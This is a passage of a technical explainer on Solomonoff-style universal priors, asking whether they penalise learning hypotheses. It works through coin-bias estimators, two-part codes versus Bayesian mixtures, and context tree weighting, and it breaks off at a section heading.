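# Do Solomonoff-style priors penalise hypotheses that contain a learning procedure?

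## How a universal prior charges for program length

A universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of data that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the 1960s as the basis for a general theory of inductive inference. Each hypothesis's starting weight depends on the length of its shortest program and halves with each additional bit. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well.

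Consider two programs that predict the flips of a coin. One gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every flip. The other estimates the probability of heads from the flips so far, so it needs code for counting and for turning counts into a probability. That code adds bits to the program, so one might expect a prior that favours short programs to penalise learning. Whether it does depends on which of several kinds of disadvantage "penalise" refers to.

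The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* dates the basic ideas to a report of November 1960. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) described four models of induction, one of which assigns each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) produce it. By his own account, he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the theory a rigorous basis a few years later. In his dissertation of January 1971, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), he proved the existence of a universal prior in the form that researchers now use.

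### Predictions, probabilities and bits

The theory treats all data as one long sequence of symbols, and all learning as an attempt to predict the next symbol. Labelling photographs, for instance, means predicting the labels in a sequence where photographs and labels alternate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference can be recast in this way. They add that only the predictions matter for making decisions, not the model behind them.

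A predictor is a rule that turns the data seen so far into probabilities for the next symbol. The fixed rule for the coin is a predictor that ignores its input. The estimating program can use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which calculates the probability of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of flips plus two. This gives 1/2 before any flip, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two heads.

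Log loss measures how well a predictor does. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, summed over the sequence. Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails:

| | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first heads | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to the second heads | 0.7 | 2/3 |
| Probability given to the tails | 0.3 | 1/4 |
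| Product | 0.147 | 1/12 |
| Log loss | 2.77 bits | 3.58 bits |

Log loss is measured in bits because it is also a code length. If a sender and a receiver run the same predictor, the sender can transmit the data in roughly as many bits as the predictor's log loss by using arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for likely symbols than for unlikely ones. The regret of one predictor relative to another is its log loss minus the other's on the same data. Here Laplace's rule has a regret of 0.82 bits relative to the fixed rule.

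Program length and log loss are both measured in bits, so one extra bit of program length cancels out one bit saved in log loss. The analysis below of how much the prior penalises learning depends on this equivalence.

### From program lengths to weights

The weights derived from program lengths must not add up to more than one, and using self-delimiting programs ensures this. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell where it ends without a separate end marker, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. Levin's dissertation gives a simple way to make any string of bits self-delimiting: write every bit twice and finish with 01. The string 101 becomes 11001101. The result is twice the original length plus two bits, and cleverer codes produce much shorter results.

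An endless sequence of fair coin flips, written as bits, begins with a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^(−ℓ). No sequence can begin with two different self-delimiting programs, so these probabilities sum to at most one. This bound, the Kraft inequality, makes 2^(−ℓ) a legitimate weight for an ℓ-bit program.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that produces it. The value depends on the reference machine (in effect, the programming language), but for any two universal machines the difference stays below a constant that is the same for every object. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, extends K from strings to hypotheses by defining K(ν) as the complexity of the hypothesis ν's number in a list of all the hypotheses.

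That list must itself be something a program can generate, and here a technical problem arises. An ordinary probability measure divides the probability of a sequence exactly among its continuations: the probability of "heads" equals that of "heads, heads" plus that of "heads, tails". No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Some candidate programs stall partway through a sequence, and no general test picks them out in advance. Levin's answer was to let them in. A semimeasure is a probability assignment in which the continuations may sum to less than the original, and the missing part corresponds to the chance that no more output ever comes. Levin also relaxed computability. He required only that a program can approximate each probability from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never overshoot it. Mathematicians call such assignments lower semicomputable.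 A program can list all of these, and the universal prior is their mixture:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The sum runs over every hypothesis ν in the list, and ν(x) is the probability ν assigns to a sequence beginning with x. A mixture predicts by taking a weighted average of its members' predictions. After each symbol, it multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the symbol, and rescales the weights. No program can compute M exactly, but M is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to its own list.

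According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), one of Solomonoff's 1964 models was already a mixture of this kind, over the computable measures alone. Levin's wider class made a universal member possible. His dissertation notes that no computable measure is universal for the computable measures.

### The most that M can lose

The central property of M is dominance, and the proof takes two lines. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking logarithms then turns a statement about probabilities into one about bits:

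M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

The left side of the second line is M's log loss on x, and the right side is ν's log loss plus ν's length. So M's regret relative to any hypothesis ν is at most K(ν) bits, however long the sequence is. For a 300-bit hypothesis and a sequence of a million symbols, the regret averages at most 0.0003 bits per symbol.

Sterkenburg states that for any mixture, any member ν and every finite sequence, the mixture's regret relative to ν is at most minus the logarithm of ν's weight. The bound therefore holds even if ν is false, the data are not random, or the coin has no stable bias.

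A toy mixture shows that the bound is often loose. Suppose the fixed rule has weight 1/4 (two bits) and Laplace's rule has weight 1/8 (three bits), far more than real programs would get. On heads, heads, tails, they contribute 0.147/4 + 1/96, or about 0.047, for a log loss of 4.41 bits. That is 1.64 bits worse than the fixed rule, against a bound of two, and 0.82 bits worse than Laplace's rule, against a bound of three. Any other members could only raise the total probability and lower the loss. M's regret relative to a hypothesis with a small weight can therefore be less than that hypothesis's full length, since other members may have predicted the same data nearly as well.

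*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013, a reissue of a paper from the mid-1980s) gives a bound on M's total prediction error for binary data from a source that a program of b bits can describe. The expected sum of squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities, over the whole sequence, is less than b times the natural logarithm of √2, or about 0.35b. For a 100-bit source, the expected total is less than 35.

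Hutter shows that alternative weights, including ones that favour learners, can raise a hypothesis's weight above 2^(−K(ν)) only by a factor limited by the length of the program that specifies them. If a program specifies weights w′, then K(ν) is at most −log₂ w′(ν) plus the length of that program, up to an additive constant. A short program that favours learners can therefore raise their weights only by a small factor.

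### A learning procedure is a hypothesis like any other

Laplace's rule can be a hypothesis in the mixture, even though a statistician might see it as a method for arriving at a theory of the coin rather than a theory itself. The two are mathematically alike here because every predictor defines a probability assignment over whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the predictor's successive predictions along it, as shown in the "Product" row of the table above.

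The products form a proper measure. For three flips, Laplace's rule gives 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the other six sequences, which add up to one. The predictions can also be recovered from the measure. Dividing the probability of "heads, heads, tails" by that of "heads, heads" gives the predicted probability of tails on the third flip after two heads. Predictors and measures are therefore two notations for the same objects, with the small exception, noted by Sterkenburg, that a measure gives no prediction after an event to which it assigned probability zero.

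Laplace's rule can be described in very different ways. Hutter derives it from a Bayesian model in which the coin has an unknown bias and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those biases, the probability of a sequence with a heads and b tails is a!b!/(a+b+1)!, which for two heads and one tail gives 2/24, or 1/12 again. One programmer might implement the rule with two counters and a division, and another with the prior over biases and an integral. Their programs differ in length and apparent purpose, but they compute the same function and so express the same hypothesis, and K(ν) depends on the shortest way to specify that hypothesis.

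The same is true of learners of any sophistication. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* points out that the mixture contains an exact copy of the reader trying to guess what comes next in the sequence. The copy starts with a very low weight because a person takes a great many bits to describe, but the regret bound holds against it as it does against the fixed rule.

A mixture can lose a learner without any change to its predictions. Suppose it contains three hypotheses: a coin with a heads probability of 0.3, a coin with a heads probability of 0.7, and the even average of those two measures. The average is a simple learner. It first predicts heads with probability 0.5, moves to 0.58 after one head, and gradually approaches the probability given by whichever coin better fits the flips. If each hypothesis has a weight of 1/3, the mixture assigns every sequence the same probability as one that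 gives 1/2 to each fixed coin and omits the learner. One cannot tell from the predictions whether the weight belonged to a learner or to the fixed rules it averages. To that extent, the weight of an individual hypothesis depends on how the mixture is written. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* develops the theory without K, and the dominance inequality still holds after such changes, with constants that depend on the weights.

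### The same prior from random bits

Solomonoff usually described his prior without a list of hypotheses. This description uses a universal machine with three tapes, for input, output and scratch work. The input and output tapes move in one direction only, so further input can extend the output but cannot change what is already printed. Such machines are called monotone machines, and the *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) introduce them as a generalisation of self-delimiting ones. If the input is a sequence of fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

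M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over all inputs that make the machine print x, excluding any input that extends another. Hutter explains that this sum equals the mixture up to a constant factor.

Learners act as decoders in this setup. The machine itself has nothing to predict, because it is deterministic and its input fixes its output. But suppose the random input begins with a short program, d bits long, that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a part for heads and a part for tails, in proportion to what Laplace's rule predicts. The program treats the remaining input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and reads as many as it needs to see which part the number falls in. It prints that symbol, divides the chosen part according to the rule's next prediction, and repeats.

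Suppose the sequence is heads, heads, tails, and heads always takes the left part of the interval. The first heads leaves the interval from 0 to 1/2. The second keeps the left two thirds of that, from 0 to 1/3. Tails then keeps the last quarter, from 1/4 to 1/3, which is 1/12 wide. The input bits 0100 place the number inside this interval, as do 010100, 01010100 and so on, with two more bits each time. Their probabilities are 1/16, 1/64, 1/256 and so on, which add up to exactly 1/12. The decoder's own d bits must come up first, which has probability 2^(−d), so the total contribution to M is 2^(−d) times 1/12.

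Coin flips can reproduce a learner's term in the mixture by spelling out a short decoder, followed by the data coded with the learner's predictions. This works because, as Levin's dissertation proves, for any computable measure there is a process that turns fair coin flips into sequences with that distribution. He proves this by locating a random number on a divided line. His proof of universality then puts the process's index, in the doubled-bit code, before the process's own input. Including the index of process number i lowers the probability by a factor of at most about i².

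The fixed rule also contributes to M as a decoder followed by coded data. Its decoder always splits the interval 70 to 30, while the decoder for Laplace's rule calculates a new split each time. In both cases, the first part of the input specifies the decoder and the rest encodes the data, using more bits for data the rule considers less probable.

### Three costs under one name

A person who asks whether the universal prior penalises learning may mean a penalty for learning itself, on top of the one for program length. Or they may be comparing a learner with a hypothesis that has the answer built in, such as the estimating program with the program that already contains 0.7. In that comparison, the built-in digits add program length, while the learner's early ignorance adds log loss. Hutter makes the related point that a theory constructed to fit the data is at least about as complex as the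 data, so the prior does not reward the tailoring. The person may also be asking about an existing hypothesis with an added clause that tells it to revise its predictions in certain circumstances. They would then want to know how much less prior weight the longer version gets than the original, and whether the clause improves the predictions enough to make up the difference.

The penalty for the length a learning procedure adds is separate from the hypothesis's overall score, and the two can move in different directions. A hypothesis that learns might get no extra penalty and still lose to a rival that happens to contain the right number. A rule for revising predictions might add a few bits to a hypothesis and reduce its log loss by hundreds of bits.

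A universal prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The weight depends only on this length, so there is no extra penalty for containing a learning procedure. A learner and a fixed rule whose shortest programs are equally long start with the same weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight either, so a program that computes for a billion steps before each prediction starts with the same weight as a program of the same length that answers at once.

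An extra penalty for learning would be hard even to define. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general from a program's text whether its predictions depend on past data. One could instead penalise programs whose text contains a recognisable learning routine, but infinitely many other programs compute the same function, some of them without a recognisable routine.

Sterkenburg doubts that M is as closely tied to simplicity as is usually claimed. He cites a representation theorem showing that the same class of universal priors arises from random inputs with many distributions other than fair coin flips, and from mixtures with any computable weights, given a suitable listing of the hypotheses. He argues that these priors predict well because of dominance, which does not require weights that track program length. If he is right, a designer could deliberately handicap certain programs,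 including learners, and the resulting prior could still count as universal. The handicap would be the designer's choice, however, and for any given hypothesis it would add a fixed number of bits to the regret bound, regardless of the length of the data.

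## A coin of unknown bias: storing the answer or learning it

A program can predict a biased coin by storing the bias or by estimating it from the flips. Storing the bias makes the program longer, and estimating it adds log loss. For a coin, both increases have simple formulas, so we can calculate which program has the higher weight after any number of flips.

### Two rules for estimating a bias

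Laplace's rule follows from the formula a!b!/(a+b+1)!, the probability of a sequence with a heads and b tails averaged evenly over all biases. One more head changes this to (a+1)!b!/(a+b+2)!. The probability that the next flip is heads is the ratio of the new value to the old one, (a+1)/(a+b+2).

The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator is a mixture that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. Its density at a bias θ is 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))), and the same calculation gives the prediction (a+½)/(a+b+1). For the sequence heads, heads, tails, it assigns successive probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6, whose product is 1/16, compared with 1/12 for Laplace's rule.

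Hutter gives a general formula that covers both. After *a* heads and *b* tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is (a+α)/(a+b+2α), as if α imaginary heads and α imaginary tails had been seen before the first flip. Laplace's rule has α = 1 and the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator has α = ½. If α were zero, the formula would give heads probability 1 after a single head, and the log loss would be infinite if the next flip were tails.

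Either rule is a very short program. It needs only two counters, an addition and a division, and the average over biases never appears in the code. A program that assumes a fixed bias needs no counters, but its code must include the value of that bias.

### A thousand flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 flips. A hypothesis that fixes the bias at 0.7 has a log loss of 0.515 bits on each head and 1.737 bits on each tail, which comes to 360.2 bits for the 700 heads and 521.1 bits for the 300 tails.

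Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 700!300!/1001!, which equals 1/1001 divided by the number of ways to arrange 700 heads among 1,000 flips. The rule's log loss is therefore the sum of log₂ 1001, or 9.97 bits, to specify that there were 700 heads, when every number from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely, and 876.1 bits to specify which arrangement occurred.

| Predictor | Log loss on the 1,000 flips |
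|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 bits |
| Fixed bias of 0.7 | 881.3 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 886.1 bits |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator | 886.6 bits |

Learning the bias with Laplace's rule thus takes 4.8 bits more than using the fixed coin. This is less than the 9.97 bits Laplace's rule needs for the number of heads, because encoding that number with the fixed coin also takes 5.2 bits. A coin with a bias of 0.7 has a 2.75% chance of landing heads exactly 700 times. Many of the extra bits accumulate early. With 70% heads throughout, the difference is 1.6 bits after 10 flips and 3.1 bits after 100.

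Laplace's rule saves 113.9 bits compared with the fair coin, far more than two counters and a division should add to a program in any convenient language. Whether it also beats the fixed coin depends on how many bits the stored bias adds.

### When a stored bias overtakes

An arbitrary coin bias with six decimal places, such as 0.700214, takes about 20 bits to write down, because there are a million possible values. If the program that stores the bias is exactly 20 bits longer than the program for Laplace's rule, the prior odds are about a million to one in favour of Laplace's rule.

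Stirling's approximation for factorials gives the regret of Laplace's rule after n flips, when the share of heads matches the bias θ:

regret ≈ ½ log₂ n − ½ log₂(2πθ(1−θ))

For a bias near 0.7, the last term is 0.2 bits. The hypothesis that stores the bias catches up with the one that learns it when the regret reaches 20 bits. This requires ½ log₂ n = 20.2, so n is about 1.45 trillion flips. At one flip per second, that would take 46,000 years.

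Real flips would delay the crossing further. Chance moves the share of heads slightly away from the true bias, and a learner follows the observed share, which saves it about 0.7 bits on average. That saving multiplies the number of flips needed by e, to about 3.9 trillion.

### Half a logarithm per parameter

The ½ log₂ n in the formula reflects how precisely n flips can determine a bias. The biases that fit the data nearly as well as the best one lie in a band whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Laplace's rule averages over all biases, and almost all of the probability it assigns to the data comes from that band. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the band has an effective width of 0.036, and −log₂ 0.036 is 4.8 bits. Hutter generalises this to a model with d adjustable parameters, for which the penalty is about (d/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant that depends on the prior and the true parameter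 values. On a million data points, learning 100 parameters adds roughly 1,000 bits.

The choice of prior over biases affects only the constant. The prior behind the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator gives a constant of about 0.3 bits, added to ½ log₂ n, for every bias strictly between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule does slightly better in the middle of the range and much worse at the ends. Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the sun would fail to rise the next day with probability 1/1,826,215. His rule's log loss over that record is 20.8 bits, compared with 11.2 bits for the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator and zero for a program that always predicts a sunrise.

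Jorma Rissanen proved in the 1980s that no predictor can do substantially better in general. Any predictor's expected regret relative to the true coin grows at least about as fast as ½ log₂ n, except on a set of biases with total length zero. The computable biases form such a set because there are only countably many of them. For each computable bias, M's regret never exceeds the length of the program that stores the bias.

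Rounding the stored bias doesn't eliminate the extra bits. A two-part code first states a bias and then encodes the flips with it. Suppose the sender can choose from 19 biases, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Naming one takes 4.2 bits. With 700 heads, 0.7 fits perfectly, and the total of 885.5 bits is slightly less than for Laplace's rule. With 725 heads, the poorer fit of the nearest options adds another 2.2 bits, so the excess over the best possible bias is 6.4 bits. The excess averages about five bits, close to that of Laplace's rule. Four times as many flips would justify steps half as large and one more bit to name the bias, so this excess also grows as ½ log₂ n.

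By dominance, a mixture of the same 19 biases never needs more bits than the two-part code. With 725 heads, mixing saves 0.9 bits, because 0.70 and 0.75 fit about equally well and the mixture counts both. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that the two-part code wastes bits because it reserves codewords for data the receiver can rule out once they know the chosen bias, namely data that would have led the sender to choose a different one. Rissanen had already shown in 1996 how to remove this redundancy.

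Laplace's rule gives a prequential code, which encodes each flip using a prediction learned from the earlier ones. Researchers have applied the same scheme to neural networks.

### How the weight changes hands

A hypothesis's posterior weight is its weight after the data have arrived. The hypothesis with the smallest sum of program length and log loss has the most posterior weight, and each bit of difference between two hypotheses' sums doubles the odds in favour of the smaller.

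Suppose three programs predict a coin with a bias of 0.700214. The first uses Laplace's rule, the second stores the rounded bias 0.7, which we assume takes five extra bits, and the third stores all six decimals, which takes 20. The table shows each program's extra length plus its regret relative to predicting with the exact bias, when the share of heads stays as close to 0.700214 as whole numbers of heads allow.

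| Flips | Laplace's rule | Stored 0.7 | Stored 0.700214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 1 million | 9.8 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 14.7 | 162 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 19.7 | 157,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 trillion | 24.7 | 157 million | 20 |

Laplace's rule has the most weight for the first 1,350 flips or so. The rounded bias then leads, by 24 to one after a million flips. Its rounding error loses only 0.00000016 bits per flip, but the loss accumulates, and Laplace's rule regains the lead after about 48 million flips. It stays ahead until the exact bias overtakes it at 1.45 trillion. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, state that for one fixed bias to beat another, the number of flips times the average saving per flip must be at least the difference in description length. Description length therefore matters less as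 flips accumulate, but a small saving per flip can take a very long time to offset a longer description.

M gives weight to all three programs, so its regret relative to the exact coin exceeds the smallest total in each row by at most a constant number of bits. The learner lowers this bound in the years before the stored answer becomes competitive, and the bound stops rising once the stored answer has the smallest total.

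The handover can be much faster when the stored answer is simple. Hutter considers a prior that gives half its weight to a coin that always lands heads and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. After n heads in a row, that coin's posterior weight is (n+1)/(n+2), which is 11/12 after 10 flips and 99/100 after 98. A single tail reduces it to zero, and from then on the predictions match Laplace's rule exactly.

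Laplace's rule alone can never lead to this conclusion. After n heads, it assigns probability (n+1)/(n+k+1) to another k heads, which falls to zero as k increases, however large n is. The uniform prior gives no single bias a positive weight, so no amount of data can confirm one. Hutter fixes this by giving every computable bias θ the weight 2^(−K(θ)).

### Learners with weights on exact answers

A learner can also mix a countable list of coins, each with a positive weight. Suppose it gives the biases with d decimal places a total weight of 1/(d(d+1)), split equally among the 10^d candidates. The bias 0.700214 then has a weight of at least one in 42 million, or about 2^-25.3. By dominance, the learner's regret relative to that coin never exceeds 25.3 bits, whereas the regret of Laplace's rule grows without limit.

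A stored answer might seem able to lose to such a learner by a wide margin, since the learner never has to name the right coin. The coding theorem limits how far behind it can be. Let w(i) be the weight of the i-th coin, and suppose a program of K(w) bits computes the weights. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose widths are the weights. Inside the i-th segment lies an interval that a string of at most −log₂ w(i) + 2 bits can pick out, by repeatedly choosing the left or right half. The segments don't overlap, so none of these strings is the beginning of another, and they form a self-delimiting code. A program can therefore specify the i-th coin by computing the weights, rebuilding the segments and reading the string. With a constant c for the fixed routines, this gives

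K(i) ≤ −log₂ w(i) + K(w) + c

The learner also needs a program for the weights and a fixed routine for averaging. The length of the weights program, K(w), appears in both programs' totals, so it cancels when the totals are compared on the same data. The stored answer's total exceeds the learner's by at most a constant plus −log₂ w(i|x), where w(i|x) is the learner's posterior weight on the i-th coin after the data x. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes this weight as w(i) times the ratio of the coin's probability for x to the mixture's.

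Early on, the learner may give the true coin a tiny weight, and storing the answer can then take many more bits than learning it. As the flips accumulate, they rule out every coin with a different bias, by the law of large numbers, so the true coin's weight w(i|x) approaches one and −log₂ w(i|x) approaches zero. Storing the answer then takes at most a constant number of bits more than learning it.

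The inequality gives only an upper limit on K(i), and the stored answer can take far fewer bits. The learner above gives a bias of 0.785398 the same weight as any other six-decimal number, but a short program can compute it because it is π/4 rounded to six places. A program that stores the answer in compressed form gains from any pattern that the weights ignore. The learner's advantage over a program that stores the answer can't exceed K(w) + c bits.

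### Choosing one hypothesis or mixing them all

In practice, people often select one model and discard the others. For a coin, this means using the hypothesis with the smallest sum of description length and log loss so far. Poland and Hutter call this static prediction and observe that training a neural network with a complexity penalty approximates it. They also study a dynamic method, which finds the shortest two-part description for each possible continuation of the data and compares the lengths.

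The two-part description of the data is never more than K bits longer than the true hypothesis's log loss, where K is that hypothesis's description length. Predicting by selection can still be much less accurate than predicting with the mixture. The mixture's expected total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most of order K. Poland and Hutter prove a bound of order 2^K for both methods of selection and show that some cases reach it.

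One such case has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, each with a description length of 10 bits. The true one predicts heads forever. Each of the others predicts heads up to a different flip and tails from then on. At each of the first 1,023 flips, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts tails. The dynamic method compares the best description that continues with heads to the best one that continues with tails. These are equally long, so it gives each outcome a probability of one half, and its total squared error, summed over both outcomes, is 511.5. The mixture counts how many surviving hypotheses predict each outcome, and its total is only about 1.3.

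Selection can fail in this way even if every hypothesis is a fixed coin. In Poland and Hutter's example, the true coin is fair and its rivals have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. All 2^N coins have a description length of N bits. A rival at a distance δ from 1/2 remains a plausible choice for around 1/δ² flips, and choosing it adds about δ² in squared error per flip, so its expected contribution is roughly the same however small δ is. Selection's total expected squared error is at least (2^N − 5)/84. For N = 20, this is more than 12,000, while the mixture's total is less than 7.

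Selection would perform better over a realistic number of coin flips than this total suggests. After n flips, the expected squared error is at most of order K/n, and the total accumulates over an astronomically long sequence. Poland and Hutter consider this error tolerable in practice, unlike the error in the example with 1,024 hypotheses, where predictions remain poor for the first thousand flips.

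They also show that selection does about as well as mixing if coins with short descriptions do not cluster too closely around the true one. Biases with finitely many binary digits meet this condition if each description is at least as long as the number of digits. The total error is then of order K, and in numerical simulations it was at most K/2. When description lengths are given by Kolmogorov complexity, their theorem yields no finite bound, and they offer a conjecture instead. The number of bits a hypothesis needs is thus a reliable guide to the total error of learning it by mixing, but with selection the error also depends on where the false hypotheses lie.

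### A bias that no program can compute

There are only countably many programs but uncountably many biases, so no program computes most biases, and no hypothesis in the universal prior can store them exactly. A bias whose binary digits were chosen by endless flips of a fair coin would almost certainly be one of these. A program can store such a bias to b binary places, but the rounding error adds a small loss on every flip, and the total becomes noticeable after roughly 4^b flips and keeps growing.

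Laplace's rule has no such limit, because it doesn't need a program for the bias. M's log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of the rule's program, whether or not the bias is computable. As Hutter points out, M's expected regret relative to the true coin after n flips is about ½ log₂ n plus a constant. If the program for Laplace's rule has 100 bits and the bias is near 0.7, M's predictions should be off by more than one percentage point on fewer than 800,000 of the first billion flips on average, or less than 0.1% of them.

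Laplace's rule eventually outweighs all the stored coins combined, for all biases outside a set of total length zero. Any mixture of stored coins gives probability one to the long-run share of heads being one of countably many computable numbers, while Laplace's rule gives this probability zero. The probability the stored coins assign to the data, divided by the probability Laplace's rule assigns, therefore tends to zero on almost every sequence drawn from Laplace's mixture of biases. In M, stored coins still give good approximations for limited periods, but in the long run the prediction comes mainly from learners.

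M still falls short on some questions about the infinite future. A predictor merges strongly with a coin if, as data arrive, its probabilities approach the coin's for all events at once, including events that no finite number of flips can settle. Leike notes that M merges strongly with every computable measure. For a coin with a computable bias r, the probability M gives to the long-run share of heads being exactly r therefore approaches 1.

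No predictor can merge strongly with every coin. The proof, which Leike credits to Daniil Ryabko, appears in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) and again in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020). For each bias p, consider the set of sequences in which the long-run share of heads is p. The coin with bias p gives this set probability 1, so a predictor that merges strongly with the coin must give the set a positive probability. But the sets don't overlap, so under any one predictor at most 10 of them can have a probability of at least 1/10, at most 100 can have a probability of at least 1/100, and so on. Only countably many can therefore have a positive probability, so M merges strongly with at most countably many coins.

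Predicting only the next few flips is easier, and Laplace's rule succeeds for every bias because the share of heads converges to the bias. Leike shows that M's short-term predictions also approach the true probabilities for coins with incomputable biases, except on a vanishing fraction of flips. He does not count the lack of strong merging as a failure of Solomonoff's prior, because no other probability measure could achieve it for every coin.

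## Hypotheses that choose between models or change model midway

Each program for the coin followed one rule for every flip. Other hypotheses contain several learning procedures and choose among them as data arrive, or follow one rule for a while and then switch to another. The code for choosing or switching makes the program longer, by an amount that depends on whether it has to specify a list of candidates, the time of the switch, or a test on the data.

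### A computable prior over learners

In most sequences, the next symbol depends on the ones just before it. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) gives an example with three probabilities. After a 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.1. After a 0, the probability of a 1 also depends on the symbol before the 0. It is 0.3 if the last two symbols were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. The contexts 1, 10 and 00 are the leaves of a tree that branches on the last symbol and then, if that symbol is 0, on the one before it.

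The tree and probabilities behind such a sequence are usually unknown to the predictor, and context tree weighting learns both. The user first fixes a maximum depth D, the largest number of past symbols that a prediction can depend on. Each tree within that depth defines a learning procedure, which sorts the data by context and runs a separate Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator at each leaf. Context tree weighting is a mixture of all these procedures.

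The weights come from a code for trees. Starting at the root, the code has a 1 if a node branches and a 0 if it is a leaf, then does the same for each of the node's branches. Nodes at depth D cannot branch, so they need no bit. For D = 3, the code for the example tree is 11000. The two 1s are for the root and the node for context 0, which both branch, and the three 0s are for the leaves. The code has five bits, so the tree has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32. The tree that never branches is a single estimator for the whole sequence, and its one-bit code gives it a weight of 1/2. There are 26 trees of depth at most three, and their weights add up to exactly one.

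Adding up the trees one by one soon becomes impossible, since there are 677 of them for D = 4 and about 2^150 for D = 8. Willems and colleagues found a recursion that gives the same total. For each context s, let P_e(s) be the probability that a single estimator assigns to the symbols that followed s, and let 0s and 1s be the contexts that reach one symbol further back. Then

P_w(s) = ½ P_e(s) + ½ P_w(0s) · P_w(1s)

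At depth D, P_w(s) is P_e(s). The two halves correspond to the two values of the next bit in the tree's code. P_w at the root is therefore the sum, over all trees, of each tree's weight times the probability it gives the data. A new symbol affects only the D + 1 nodes along one path, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

Willems and colleagues work through the seven symbols 0110100, which follow a past ending in 010. Three of the seven, 1, 0 and 0, come after a 1. A single estimator gives these three a probability of 1/16 and branching further gives 3/32, which average to 5/64. The same calculation gives 11/256 for the four symbols that come after a 0. At the root, a single estimator for all seven symbols gives 5/2048 and branching gives 11/256 × 5/64. Their average is 95/32768, a log loss of 8.4 bits. The true tree with its true probabilities has a log loss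 of 7.4 bits, so the mixture's regret is only about one bit.

### Three leaves and a thousand symbols

For longer sequences, a bound separates the bits for choosing a tree from the bits for learning its probabilities. If a tree has m leaves and its code takes Γ bits, then after T symbols (with T at least m) the mixture's code for the data exceeds the log loss of that tree, with the best possible probabilities at its leaves, by less than

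Γ + m(½ log₂(T/m) + 1) + 2

Here are the three terms for the example tree with D = 3 and 1,000 symbols:

| Source of the extra bits | Bits |
|---|---|
| Structure of the tree | 5 |
| Learning three probabilities | at most 15.6 |
| Arithmetic coding | at most 2 |
| Total | at most 22.6 |

The first term follows from dominance. The second is the usual half a logarithm per parameter, counted once for each leaf. The two bits for arithmetic coding are there because a codeword must have a whole number of bits, and they disappear if only predictions are needed. The bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) compares it with Rissanen's lower bound for tree sources and finds the same leading term.

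Whether the extra leaves are worth having depends on the data. Over a long run of the example source, predicting with its true probabilities gives a log loss of about 0.80 bits per symbol, while a predictor that ignores context can do no better than 0.90. The three-leaf tree therefore saves about 100 bits over 1,000 symbols compared with the tree that never branches. Its code is four bits longer, and learning three probabilities instead of one adds about 10 bits, so it should need fewer bits in total within roughly a hundred symbols.

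A tree with too few leaves has a log loss per symbol that is higher by a constant amount, however long the sequence runs. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) shows that each tree's log loss per symbol approaches a limit, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Unnecessary leaves therefore add only a few bits in total, which become negligible per symbol as the sequence grows.

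The prior over trees penalises branching but not learning, since all 26 trees learn. Willems and colleagues also describe how to remove the penalty for branching, by changing the two halves in the recursion so that all trees get the same weight. With D = 8, every tree would then have a penalty of about 150 bits, including the one that never branches. Under the original weights, the three-leaf tree still has a penalty of five bits at D = 8, because none of its leaves reaches the maximum depth. The method remains in use. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026), for example, uses it to build the predictors behind a statistical estimate.

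### A change at a stated date

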